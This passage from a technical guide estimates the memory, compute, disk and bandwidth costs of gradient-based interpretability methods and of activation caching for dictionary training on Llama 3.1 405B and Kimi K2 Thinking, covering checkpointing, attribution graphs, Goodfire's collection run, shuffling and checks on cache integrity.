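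Korthikanti and colleagues based the factor of 34 on an older design, with an ungated MLP, dropout and trainable weights. They itemized the total, so each part can be replaced. The table shows bytes per token in one layer, divided by the model's width.

| Stored for the backward pass | Original estimate | Llama 3.1 405B, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to normalization | 4 | 4 |
| Input to the query, key and value matrices | 2 | 0 |
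| Queries, keys and values | 6 | 2.25 |
| Attention output | 2 | 2 |
| Input to the MLP | 2 | 0 |
| Values inside the MLP | 16 | 19.5 |
| Dropout masks | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **34** | **27.75** |

The wide gated MLP cancels much of the saving from frozen weights. Llama's MLP is 3.25 times as wide as its residual stream, and simple code stores $g$, $u$ and $\text{SiLU}(g)$, each taking 6.5 bytes per element of the residual stream. The total for 4,096 tokens is 235 GB, or 180 GB with a fused kernel that recomputes $\text{SiLU}(g)$. Code that normalizes in 32-bit precision and copies the keys and values to all 128 heads takes about 300 GB. The original estimate of 290 GB is still a good planning figure for plain PyTorch.

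Compression can reduce MLP storage in some models. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cut memory per token by about 30% in two models without changing any values. The method relies on an activation function that outputs many exact zeros, so it doesn't help with Llama or Kimi.

Tensor parallelism over eight GPUs divides only part of the 290 GB. According to Korthikanti and colleagues, it splits 24 of the 34 units, and every GPU stores a full copy of the other 10. Each GPU therefore stores $10 + 24/8 = 13$ units, or 110 GB, but an H200 has only 40 GB left after loading its share of Llama's weights. Sequence parallelism, which also divides the normalization steps between the GPUs by token position, reduces the 110 GB to 36 GB, which would take up most of that 40 GB.

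### Recomputing activations instead of storing them

Checkpointing, also called activation recomputation, solves this by storing only the input to each layer and running the layer forward again when the backward pass needs the missing values. At 4,096 tokens, the stored inputs take $2sbhL$ bytes, which is 17 GB for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.6 GB for Kimi K2 Thinking. For Llama, the layer in progress takes about 2 GB more. Under ordinary tensor parallelism, each GPU keeps all 17 GB of Llama's layer inputs, which fits in the 40 GB left on an H200.

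Checkpointing adds one extra forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30–40% more time in training, close to the one-third expected from adding 2 FLOPs per parameter per token to the usual 6. With frozen weights, the expected increase is one-half, because the baseline is only 4 FLOPs. At 40% of peak speed, eight H200s would need about 3 seconds for a checkpointed forward and backward pass over 4,096 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 2 seconds if all the activations fit in memory.

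For longer texts, the software can store only every $K$-th layer input. It then recomputes $K$ layers at a time and briefly holds all of their intermediate values:

$$\text{bytes per GPU} \approx sbh\left(\frac{2L}{K} + cK\right), \qquad K_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{c}} .$$

Here $c$ is the number of units one layer stores on each GPU. The frozen column above gives $c \approx 7$ with eight GPUs, because each GPU keeps a full copy of the normalization inputs and an eighth of the rest. The best $K$ is then 6, which lowers the memory at 4,096 tokens from 17 GB to under 6 GB per GPU. Each layer still reruns once, so the compute stays the same.

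Checkpointing can cause problems in experiments that use hooks, because the hooks run again during recomputation. A hook that appends activations to a list will save two copies. A hook that steers the model has to make exactly the same change both times, or the gradient will be computed from activations that differ from those that produced the loss.

### Mixture-of-experts and quantized models

In an MoE layer, a tiny change in the activation alters how much weight the router gives each chosen expert, which gradients can measure, but it almost never changes which experts are chosen. For each token at each of Kimi K2 Thinking's MoE layers, the gradient therefore contains no information about what the 376 experts that were not chosen would have output.

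When the contrasting prompt sends a token to different experts, the attribution patching estimate leaves out the effect of the switch. Saving the router's choices for both prompts takes little storage, and researchers can use ordinary activation patching wherever the choices differ. Reusing the saved choices during checkpointing also helps, since a small rounding difference could otherwise make the router pick another expert when the forward pass is recomputed.

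Gradients can pass through quantized weights as long as the weights stay frozen, because the software can unpack $W$ to bf16 and compute $GW$ as usual. But inference servers use special kernels for 4-bit weights and fused experts, and these kernels usually have no backward pass. Servers also tend to save memory by turning off PyTorch's record of operations, which PyTorch needs to compute gradients.

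Converting the entire model to bf16 avoids the 4-bit kernels but more than triples the weight memory of Kimi K2 Thinking, which then needs a B300 server or two H200 servers. Keeping the weights in 4-bit and unpacking them to bf16 one layer at a time, in both the forward and backward passes, takes less memory. The experts of one Kimi layer take 34 GB in bf16, or about 4 GB on each of eight GPUs. QLoRA, a common method for fine-tuning on top of frozen 4-bit weights, works this way, but a researcher may have to write the equivalent code for Kimi's fused experts.

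Formats that also round activations, such as Meta's FP8 version of Llama 3.1 405B, need one more approximation in the backward pass. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient would vanish. The usual workaround is to pass the gradient through the rounding step unchanged. The bf16 version doesn't need this approximation.

Existing tools help only partly at this scale. NNsight supports gradients, and MegaTrain shows that backpropagation can work through a large MoE model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The main open-source library for attribution graphs, circuit-tracer, supported models of up to 14 billion parameters at its release in 2025. Its package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists only 16- and 32-bit formats for loading models. Getting gradients from Kimi K2 Thinking will probably take engineering time as well as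 GPU time.

### Why attribution graphs need so many backward passes

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term that makes up the difference. The model's output stays exactly the same. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values for the prompt. The input to each latent is then a weighted sum of earlier latents, along with the token embeddings and error terms. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the strength

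$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly the target's input responds to it.

To find the edges into one target, the software places the target's encoder vector at its layer and position and runs a backward pass from there. This gives a gradient at every earlier layer and position. The dot products of these gradients with the decoder vectors of all earlier latents give every incoming edge at once. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses circuit-tracer, describes the same procedure. Each target needs its own backward pass because its encoder vector is different.

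With about 100 active latents per token position, a 100-token prompt needs around 10,000 backward passes. Ameisen and colleagues note that the compute grows linearly with the number of active latents. It grows faster with prompt length, because doubling the prompt doubles both the number of targets and the compute per pass.

Each pass takes much less compute than a normal backward pass because gradients don't enter the MLPs and the fixed attention patterns remove the paths through queries and keys. In Llama 3.1 405B, this leaves only the value and output matrices of the attention blocks, which hold 36 billion of the 405 billion parameters. For a 100-token prompt, 10,000 passes would take less than half a minute on eight H200s at 40% of peak speed. A 1,000-token prompt would take about 38 minutes, and its full table of edges would fill 40 GB at 4 bytes per edge. Real software will probably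 be slower, and these figures leave out the much larger amount of compute needed to train the transcoders.

Most of this work goes into parts of the graph that researchers never examine. Ameisen and colleagues usually prune about 90% of the nodes while losing only 20% of the explained behaviour. Adaptive construction is meant to avoid computing those nodes. The software first computes the edges into the output logits and estimates which latents influence the logits most. It then computes the edges into those latents, updates the estimates and repeats this for the next most influential latents until it reaches a set number of nodes.

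Circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 latents would cut the 1,000-token example from 38 minutes to about 3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* justifies the limit by arguing that the remaining nodes are unlikely to matter. On long prompts, a researcher can check this by raising the limit once and seeing whether the main paths change. The library runs 256 backward passes at a time by default. For 100 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, the gradients of one such batch take 0.8 GB per layer, so it's best to compute the dot products layer by layer instead of keeping the gradients for all 126 layers.

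*ADAG* (2026) builds a graph without transcoders, using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. It runs a backward pass from the highest logits, keeps the neurons whose attribution exceeds a threshold, and computes edges only between those. This avoids training transcoders for a 405-billion-parameter model, but neurons are usually harder to interpret than transcoder latents.

### Fine-tuning a dictionary end to end

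End-to-end training teaches an SAE which reconstruction errors affect the model's output, whereas normal training penalizes all errors of the same size equally. During end-to-end training, the reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the later layers run on it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines the loss as the KL divergence, which measures how far the resulting next-token probabilities differ from the original ones. The gradient has to pass back through all the later layers to reach the SAE.

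End-to-end training of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rules out most of the usual ways to save compute. Researchers can't train on shuffled activations from disk, because the later layers need whole texts in order. They also can't stop the forward pass at the SAE's layer or train several SAEs on one set of stored activations. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that training six SAEs end-to-end at a middle layer can take up to 48 times as much language-model compute. This is the product of 4 for the additional passes, 2 for running the full model and 6 for not sharing activations. The factor of 4 counts a backward pass as two forward passes, but with frozen weights a backward pass takes only about as much compute as one forward pass, so the total is closer to 36 times.

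Karvonen's solution is to train the SAE normally and use the end-to-end loss only for the last 25 million tokens. In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, but did worse when the SAE could use only 20 latents per token. Results on more practical tests were mixed. For some SAEs, the fine-tuning made it easier to find a latent for a given concept but harder to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier.

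Fine-tuning an SAE in the middle of Llama 3.1 405B requires, for each token, a full forward pass for the original output, then a forward pass, a recomputation and a backward pass through the upper half of the model. At 40% of peak speed, 25 million tokens take about 36 H200-hours, or four and a half hours on one server. A billion tokens would take over 1,400 H200-hours. These figures exclude the SAE's own compute, and a model this large may need more than 25 million tokens. Because the SAE is being trained, its parameters need the full 12 bytes each.

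### Offloading the weights to host memory

CPU offloading also works for backward passes. MegaTrain uses it for full training, keeping the weights in CPU memory. While the GPU computes one layer, the system fetches the next layer's weights and sends finished gradients back to the CPU, which also runs the optimizer. Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of CPU memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 120-billion-parameter model needs 1.44 TB, almost all of that memory.

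MegaTrain was fast for an offloading system. On a GH200, which has an unusually fast link between CPU and GPU, it ran a 14-billion-parameter model at 264 trillion FLOPs per second, 1.84 times the speed of DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 with offloading. On an A100 with an ordinary PCIe link, it ran a 32-billion-parameter model at 114 trillion, over a third of the card's peak. Turning off the overlap between transfers and computation lowered the speed by 31%. Offloading everything made MegaTrain somewhat slower than other systems on models small enough for them to handle well. In one such test, it ran at 406 trillion FLOPs per second, compared with 501 trillion for FSDP, PyTorch's standard system for splitting up models.

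These results used large batches, often more than 100,000 tokens per step, but interpretability experiments are usually much smaller. With frozen weights, the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B would fit in the same 1.5 TB of host memory. The GPU needs the weights once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and each transfer takes about 16 seconds. A 100-token prompt would therefore take 32 seconds, compared with around a tenth of a second on eight H200s. With 8,000 tokens in the batch, the arithmetic takes about 50 seconds, and most of the copying can happen during that time. The single GPU is then only eight times slower than eight GPUs, so each GPU does roughly the same work per hour in both setups.

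Offloading therefore works well for experiments that can batch many prompts into each pass, such as attribution patching over a dataset, but poorly for testing one prompt at a time.

### Choosing between gradients and interventions

The table gives the number of passes for one pair of prompts on Llama 3.1 405B. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and checkpointing adds another forward pass. The compute estimate for the attribution graph accounts for its backward passes, which take less compute than a standard backward pass.

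| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, every layer at one position | 128 forward | 128 |
| Activation patching, every attention head | 16,130 forward | 16,130 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| Attribution patching, then patching the top 200 | 202 forward, 1 backward | 204 |
| Integrated gradients on the input, 5 points | 5 forward, 5 backward | 15 |
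| Attribution graph, 7,500 targets | 1 forward, 7,500 partial backward | about 670 |

Attribution patching, which uses gradients, needs fewer passes than activation patching when there are more than two components to test. But activation patching measures each effect directly, works on an inference server with quantized weights, and is quick on short prompts. A forward pass over 100 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 0.03 seconds on eight H200s at 40% of peak speed, so testing every layer takes 3 or 4 seconds. Testing every attention head takes about 7 minutes for one prompt and nearly 5 days for 1,000 prompts. Attribution patching would take under 2 minutes for the same 1,000 prompts.

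A sensible rule is to use activation patching for up to a few hundred components on a modest number of prompts, and beyond that to rank the components with gradients and then patch the top few hundred. Kramár and colleagues recommend this combination of ranking and patching. Patching removes false positives from the ranking, but it can't recover an important component that ranked near the bottom.

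Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons for such misses. First, attention can be saturated, so a small change in a query or key has no effect even though a large one would. Directly recomputing the attention weights fixes this and takes less compute than two forward passes. Second, a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, which makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors. They address this by blocking the gradient at one layer at a time, which takes an extra backward pass per layer, or 126 for Llama 3.1 405B. To check for components the estimate still misses, they patch random groups of the low-ranked ones.

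Using some of the exact measurements across the whole ranking may work better than using them all on the top components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors on a prompt often lean in the same direction. They patch a small sample from across the ranking, shift all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining measurements to patch the top components. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with patching only the top components for the same running time. The method also lowered the error on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their 256 measurements per layer would take about 32,000 passes on Llama 3.1 405B, or 14 minutes per short prompt, so it is better to start with fewer.

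*When Attribution Patching Lies* corrects the estimates with second derivatives instead, which takes only two backward passes per prompt. But fused attention kernels generally don't support second derivatives, so the full attention tables have to be stored in memory again. Across all the layers of Llama 3.1 405B, they take less than 1 GB at 100 tokens but more than the model at 4,096 tokens.

Activation patching remains the better option up to a larger experiment size on Kimi K2 Thinking than on Llama. It runs on Kimi's released 4-bit weights on a single H200 server, takes less than a tenth of Llama's compute per token, and includes the effect of switching experts. Gradients become worthwhile when the experiment covers thousands of components or a large dataset, or when the researcher already has enough memory for the bf16 model.

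## Collecting activations and sizing the disk

Patching and attribution experiments usually read an activation once and discard it. For dictionary training, researchers often write activations to disk first so they can reuse them. The size of this cache is easy to calculate in advance. Writing it without slowing the model down and reading it back quickly in shuffled order take more planning.

### How much space the activations take

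The size of an activation cache is

$$\text{disk} = T \times S \times d \times b ,$$

for $T$ tokens at $S$ sites, with $b$ bytes for each of the $d$ values in a vector. A site is one place in the network where a hook copies a vector, such as the residual stream after layer 40. The table gives the totals for one billion tokens in a 16-bit format. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| Sites, for one billion tokens | Kimi K2 Thinking | Llama 3.1 405B |
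|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | 14.3 TB | 32.8 TB |
| Input and output of one MLP | 28.7 TB | 65.5 TB |
| Residual stream at every layer | 0.87 PB | 4.1 PB |
| Input and output of every MLP | 1.75 PB | 8.3 PB |

The last row is for a CLT, which needs both vectors at every layer. A cache of the residual stream after every layer can't replace them, because subtracting neighbouring layers gives only the sum of the attention and MLP outputs.

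Recording activations from every layer takes hardly any extra computation, because the model computes them all anyway. Ameisen and colleagues note that collecting from all layers takes the same FLOPs as collecting from one, but multiplies the network bandwidth needed by the number of layers.

The formula matches the sizes that other groups report. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, needed about 100 TiB to store activations for 8 billion tokens at one site of the 9-billion-parameter model. With a width of 3,584 and 4 bytes per value, the formula gives 115 TB, or 104 TiB (a tebibyte is about 10% larger than a terabyte). Using this 32-bit format doubles every figure in the table above. SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, also defaults to 32-bit, so it is best to check this setting before a large run.

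*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, gives about 20 TB as the uncompressed size of a cache for 300 million tokens of Llama-3.2-1B. That model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so 20 TB is enough for only one 16-bit vector per token at each layer. Storing both the input and the output would take 39 TB, so anyone scaling up from the published figure could end up with half the disk they need.

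### Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's run is a rare public example of activation collection from a trillion-parameter model. The company recorded the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia by its own estimate. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations, and ten nodes finished the job in six hours. The GPU time follows from the speed:

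$$\frac{3\times10^{9}\ \text{tokens}}{14{,}000\ \text{tokens/s}} \approx 59.5\ \text{node-hours}, \qquad 59.5 \times 8 \approx 480\ \text{GPU-hours}.$$

At 14,336 bytes per token, each node produced about 200 MB of activations per second. Goodfire's compression reduced this to 150 MB per second, and the total from 43 TB to about 33 TB. One hard drive can write at roughly either rate if it writes sequentially. The ten nodes together produced 2 GB per second before compression, which is a lot for a small shared file server.

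Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same hardware. That would be around 500 tokens per second per node, 28 times slower. Goodfire doesn't say how much of the difference came from the inference server's batching and how much from the way it copied the activations.

The 480 GPU-hours cover only collecting the activations. If a model has to write the texts first, that could easily take longer than the collection. Using existing text avoids this step, but the text may contain few examples of what the researcher wants to study, such as a model's reasoning.

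Goodfire names neither the GPU nor the layer, so any estimate of how efficiently the run used its hardware depends on assumptions about both. A full forward pass takes 64 billion FLOPs per token, so 14,000 tokens per second would be 112 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU. That is 11% of peak 16-bit speed on an H100 or H200, and 5% on a B200. If Goodfire stopped the forward pass after the recorded layer, the real figures are lower. Stopping early is a simple way to save compute, since recording activations halfway up the model doesn't require running the upper half.

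These percentages are well below the 40% assumed in earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 405B. MoE models are harder to run efficiently because the router divides each batch among hundreds of experts. When Kimi K2 Thinking processes 8,192 tokens at once, each expert receives about 170 of them on average. At 40% of peak, eight H200s would run Llama at about 3,900 tokens per second and need 570 GPU-hours for a billion tokens. At 11%, they would need about 2,000 GPU-hours. The only good way to find out which figure is closer is a test run of a few minutes.

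With these speeds, the formula also gives the rate at which one node produces activations:

| Sites | Kimi K2 Thinking, 14,000 tokens/s | Llama 3.1 405B, 3,900 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | 0.2 GB/s | 0.13 GB/s |
| Residual stream at every layer | 12 GB/s | 16 GB/s |
| Input and output of every MLP | 24 GB/s | 32 GB/s |

Almost any storage system can write one layer's activations as fast as the model produces them, but recording every layer requires several fast flash drives working in parallel, or a network connection of well over 100 gigabits per second for each node.

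### Moving the vectors from the GPU to the disk

The GPU, the link to the CPU and the disk all run at different speeds, and the disk may pause for a second or more at a time. Goodfire's pipeline keeps these differences from slowing the model down.

The first step is to run only prefill on finished texts. This is faster than generation and produces vectors in large blocks, whereas each generation pass would produce only one vector per text.

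Goodfire's hook reads the residual stream after the all-reduce, when all eight GPUs hold identical copies, so the pipeline needs to save only one. Saving all eight would turn the 43 TB into 344 TB. Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib handles sites where no GPU ever holds the whole vector, such as the individual neurons of a split MLP. Each GPU saves its own part with a label, and the researcher joins the parts afterwards.

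Next, the hook copies the vectors to the staging buffer in GPU memory. Inference servers reuse memory quickly, so without this copy the next layers could overwrite the activations before they leave the GPU. The copy is fast because the data stays in GPU memory, and reserving the buffer in advance avoids a pause to allocate it. For one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, 8,192 tokens take up 117 MB, so a 2 GB buffer can absorb a delay of about 10 seconds. The same tokens take up 7.2 GB across all 61 layers, so the buffer has to empty while the forward pass is still running.

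The hook also puts a small record in a queue. The record gives the location of the copied vectors, identifies the texts they belong to, and includes a marker that the GPU sets once the copy is complete. A separate CPU thread waits for this marker before it reads the data. The copy runs in the background, so without the marker the thread could read it half-finished and save a mixture of old and new values.

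That thread then moves the vectors into pinned CPU memory, which the operating system does not relocate. The GPU can transfer data directly into pinned memory while it continues computing. Transfers to ordinary memory are slower and usually make the program wait. Pinned memory is limited, so DMI-Lib moves the data to ordinary memory as soon as it arrives and frees the pinned space for the next transfer.

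Finally, another thread collects the vectors into large blocks, compresses them and writes them to disk. If the disk pauses, vectors accumulate in CPU memory while the model keeps running. 1 TB of CPU memory would fill in 83 minutes at 200 MB per second, or in 82 seconds at the 12 GB per second of an all-layer run.

Asynchronous copying helps more when there is more data to move. Yu and colleagues timed one prefill pass of Qwen3-1.7B while saving hidden states and logits. PyTorch hooks with blocking copies more than doubled the running time, while DMI-Lib added 1.4%. When they removed DMI-Lib's GPU staging buffer and used Python-style hooks, the overhead rose to 22%. But small models produce far more activation data per FLOP than large ones. Counting only the hidden states, this test moved more than 100 times as much data per FLOP as Goodfire's run.

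The 200 MB of activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking takes about 4 milliseconds to cross a 50 GB/s link, so a blocking transfer would slow the model by less than 1%, apart from the delay in restarting the GPU's work. A blocking write to a disk that accepts 200 MB/s would double the run time. Researchers who record a single layer can probably use a simple blocking copy to the CPU, as long as a separate thread writes the data to disk. The full pipeline becomes important when they record many layers.

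A larger buffer can't make up for storage that is too slow on average. In a test with 325 hooks that included full attention tables, prefill with DMI-Lib took about seven to eight times as long as normal, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Skipping the activations of some texts cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. Skipping is acceptable for dictionary training if the texts are chosen at random. If the system mostly skips long texts because they fill the buffer, the training data will contain too few activations from late positions.

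### Keeping track of which token a vector belongs to

An activation is of little use if researchers can't find the text that produced it. Inference servers make that text difficult to find because they rearrange texts to keep the GPUs busy.

SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated texts into one long sequence, so the hook receives a single table with one row per token and no boundaries between texts. SGLang also processes long texts in chunks, so the vectors for one document can arrive at different times, with vectors from other documents in between. Some of the server's internal fields, possibly including sequence lengths, also change meaning between prefill and generation.

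Goodfire's writer thread undoes all of this before saving anything. It splits each table into separate texts and calculates each token's position in the original text by adding its position within the chunk to the chunk's starting position. It then labels each piece with a text identifier, its token positions and its chunk number. A text identifier and a position take about 12 bytes per token, less than 0.1% of the size of a Kimi vector, so there's no reason to leave them out.

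Prefix caching, which is on by default in many servers, can leave gaps in the collected activations. When two texts begin the same way, the server reuses the keys and values from the first and skips the computation for the shared part, so the hook never runs on those tokens in the second text. Turning prefix caching off for the collection run avoids this.

Researchers also have to decide which tokens to keep. Lieberum and colleagues leave out padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. In many models, the activation at the first position is far larger than the others, and a few such vectors could dominate the training error.

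### Why the order of the activations matters

Dictionary training updates the weights after each batch of perhaps 4,096 activations. If the activations were read from disk in their original order and each text had 1,024 tokens, a batch would cover only four texts. Each update would then push the dictionary towards the subjects of those four texts, and the next would push it towards the subjects of another four. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results.

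It's less clear how thorough the shuffle has to be. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in groups of about a million. Each group held about 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, so a batch had around four tokens from each text. They speculate that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but didn't test this systematically. Ameisen and colleagues shuffled everything and suspect that a partial shuffle would do just as well. Neither group reports a comparison. Shuffling the texts before running the model is still sensible, since the text for a billion tokens takes up only a few gigabytes.

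A partial shuffle for one layer fits easily in memory. A million activations take 14 GB for Kimi K2 Thinking and 33 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. But CLT training needs each token's vectors from all layers together, so a million tokens take 1.75 TB for Kimi and 8.3 TB for Llama, more than most servers have in CPU memory.

Researchers can also use a shuffled buffer instead of a cache. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran the language model during SAE training, kept a buffer of a million tokens and drew random batches from it. It trained the SAEs for all the studied layers together, so each forward pass supplied activations for all of them. This needs almost no disk, but every later dictionary requires running the language model again. Lieberum and colleagues prefer a buffer only if disk space is short, the disks are slow, or the researcher already knows the exact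 training settings. They found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

### Shuffling more data than one machine can hold

A full shuffle is simple if the data fits in memory. If it doesn't, the file can be left as it is and the vectors read in random order. Hard drives are too slow for this because they manage only one or two hundred random reads per second, or about 2 MB per second at 14 kB per vector. Flash drives are much faster at random reads, so a cache that fits uncompressed on a server's own flash drives may not need a separate shuffle.

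For larger caches, Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes two methods its interpretability team used. In the first, the team chose a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among $K$ jobs. Each job read all of the data and kept only the vectors in its share. This was quick to program but scaled badly, because adding jobs didn't reduce how much each one had to read. By the time the team was working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 paper on a small transformer, the dataset had reached 100 TB. At 1 GB per second, each job would need about 28 hours to read it.

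The second method works in several passes. Each of $N$ jobs reads its own $1/N$ of the data, shuffles it and writes it out as $K$ files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the vectors for the first $1/K$ of the final order, the second files contain the next $1/K$, and so on. Each of these groups of files still needs shuffling, but it is only $1/K$ as large as the original dataset. One machine shuffles the group if it fits in memory, and otherwise the jobs split it again.

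With $M$ bytes of memory and $K$ files per job, $p$ passes can therefore shuffle $M \times K^{p-1}$ bytes. In Anthropic's example, each job has 100 GB of memory and 100 files, so one pass can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 10 TB, three 1 PB and four 100 PB.

Goodfire's 43 TB of uncompressed vectors would need three passes with those settings. A server with 500 GB of free memory could do it in two, since each of the 100 groups would be 430 GB. The two passes would read 86 TB and write 86 TB, which would take just under five hours at a combined 10 GB per second. With the first method, the 100 jobs would read a total of 4.3 PB.

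The simplest way to shuffle also needs disk space for two copies of the data, or 86 TB in this example, because the original has to stay until the first pass has finished writing. The collection job can avoid the second copy by doing the first pass itself. Its writer thread sends each vector to one of 100 files at random, and the training job later loads one file at a time and shuffles it in memory. Each vector must be stored with its text and position labels, because the order no longer identifies it.

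Researchers usually need some activations in their original order too. To learn what a latent responds to, they look at the tokens that activate it most strongly and how it behaves on the surrounding text. Anthropic uses a dataset of 100 million tokens for this. Storing one layer's activations for that many tokens takes 1.4 TB for Kimi K2 Thinking and 3.3 TB for Llama 3.1 405B.

Even with an ordered copy, the strongest examples for each latent are scattered across the dataset. Anthropic's first version loaded them separately for each group of latents, which meant reading a lot of unneeded data. The team added a pass that reads the activations in order and saves the required ones to a separate file for each group. Later jobs can then read a single file from start to finish.

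### Reading fast enough to keep the GPUs busy

During SAE training, a GPU finishes with each activation quickly and soon needs the next. By the 6-FLOP rule, training an SAE with about $2md$ parameters takes $12md$ FLOPs per token. If the GPUs together achieve $F$ FLOPs per second, they get through $F/(12md)$ tokens per second. Each token takes $d \times b$ bytes, so the read speed is

$$R = \frac{F}{12md} \times db = \frac{Fb}{12m} .$$

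The width cancels out. A wider model has larger activations, but the SAE takes proportionally longer to process them. The required speed therefore depends on the number of latents and on the GPUs, and is the same for Kimi K2 Thinking and Llama 3.1 405B. For eight H100s at 40% of peak speed and 16-bit activations, it comes to:

| Latents | Read speed | Time to read 43 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 GB/s | 22 minutes |
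| 131,072 | 4 GB/s | 3 hours |
| 1,048,576 | 0.5 GB/s | 24 hours |

We can check the formula against results from Lieberum and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds. With Gemma 2 9B's activations in 32-bit precision, that is 1.3 GB per second. The formula gives almost the same figure for these chips at the reported 50.8% utilization. Lieberum and colleagues also say that a single SAE on this model needs over 1 GiB per second.

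The table's read speed for 16,384 latents is probably higher than needed in practice. Lieberum and colleagues found that with small SAEs, the transfer to the accelerator took longer than the training step, so the chips would not reach 40% of their peak. But software that skips the arithmetic for inactive latents trains faster, so it can need several times the read speed in the table.

Training several SAEs on the same activations multiplies the load on the disk if each job reads from it separately. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this with shared data servers. Each server handled one part of the dataset and kept recent batches in a memory buffer that all the training jobs read from. When a job fell too far behind, the servers went through the dataset again so that it could get the batches it had missed. As a result, the SAEs did not always train on the same data in the same order, which Lieberum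 and colleagues considered a minor drawback given the faster reading.

How a large dictionary is distributed across GPUs also affects which activations each GPU needs. With data parallelism, each GPU holds the whole dictionary and reads different activations. Draye and colleagues instead split the latents of their CLTs across the GPUs, so every GPU needs the same activations. In that case, it's best to read the activations from disk once and share them over the fast connections between the GPUs.

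Network storage can be much slower than its specifications suggest. In tests on an A100 with GPT-2 activations, *How Small Can We Go?* reports that throughput fell from 117,000 to 75,000 tokens per second when the cache moved from a local disk to a network volume. The volume's read speed varied between 60 and 840 MB per second across runs. Lieberum and colleagues store their activations in files of 10 to 20 GiB, which lets the disk read in long stretches. If the loader still can't keep up, the remaining option is to read less data, by compressing the activations or by replaying a smaller set, which cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026).

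### Checking the cache before training on it

A faulty cache rarely stops the training. The SAE will fit almost any vectors, and the problem may only become visible when the latents turn out to make no sense. A few checks can find most errors before that, ideally on the first few million tokens of a run:

- Compare the number of saved vectors with the number of tokens in the texts. Too few can mean that prefix caching was on, and too many that the pipeline saved duplicates.
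- For each text, check that the positions run from the first token to the last without gaps or repeats. This finds chunks that went missing, arrived twice or ended up under the wrong text.
- Store a checksum for every file and compare it after each transfer. It will reveal files that are incomplete or damaged.
- Compute the mean and spread of the vectors in each file. Files that differ sharply from the rest may contain zeros or vectors from another layer. Infinite values usually mean that the activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number that the fp16 format can hold. Bf16 has a much wider range.
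- Run a random sample of texts through the model again with ordinary hooks and compare the results with the cache.

The last check is the most useful because it tests the whole pipeline. It can catch partial sums, a missing residual, a wrong layer and vectors that the server overwrote before they were fully copied. The sample doesn't need to be large: if 1% of the texts are faulty, a random sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. The values won't match exactly, because rounding varies with batch size. In an MoE model, a few larger deviations are normal because rounding can change which experts the router picks.

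Misaligned tokens are the easiest error to miss, because every vector is genuine and only its label is wrong. *How Small Can We Go?* tested its cache in two ways after every software change. The cache's correlation with itself had to be exactly 1, and its correlation with a copy shifted by one token had to be much lower. The second test shows whether the comparison can detect an error of a single position. The shifted correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, so a researcher working with a larger model should measure them on that model before choosing a threshold.

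Timing errors often appear only under load. A pipeline may work while the disk keeps up, then start overwriting its buffer once the disk falls behind. To expose these errors before the full run, researchers can deliberately slow the disk during a short test run, then repeat the comparison with ordinary hooks.

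## Storing fewer and smaller activations

An activation cache may be too big to keep even if it has no errors. Goodfire's run produced 43 TB for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking before compression, and the same number of tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would take 98 TB. Researchers can recompute activations whenever training needs them, which takes GPU time; train repeatedly on a smaller cache, which may leave out rare concepts; or store each value in fewer bits, which adds a small error to every vector. Combining the last two methods might reduce the 43 TB to little more than 1 TB for some dictionaries.

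### Recomputing activations during training

A shuffled buffer in memory can replace the cache, but the language model then has to run again every time training uses an activation.

The break-even point depends on three times per token: $g$ to run the model, $w$ to write the activation to disk, and $r$ to read it back. If training uses each activation $n$ times, recomputing takes $ng$ and caching takes $g + w + nr$, so caching is faster when

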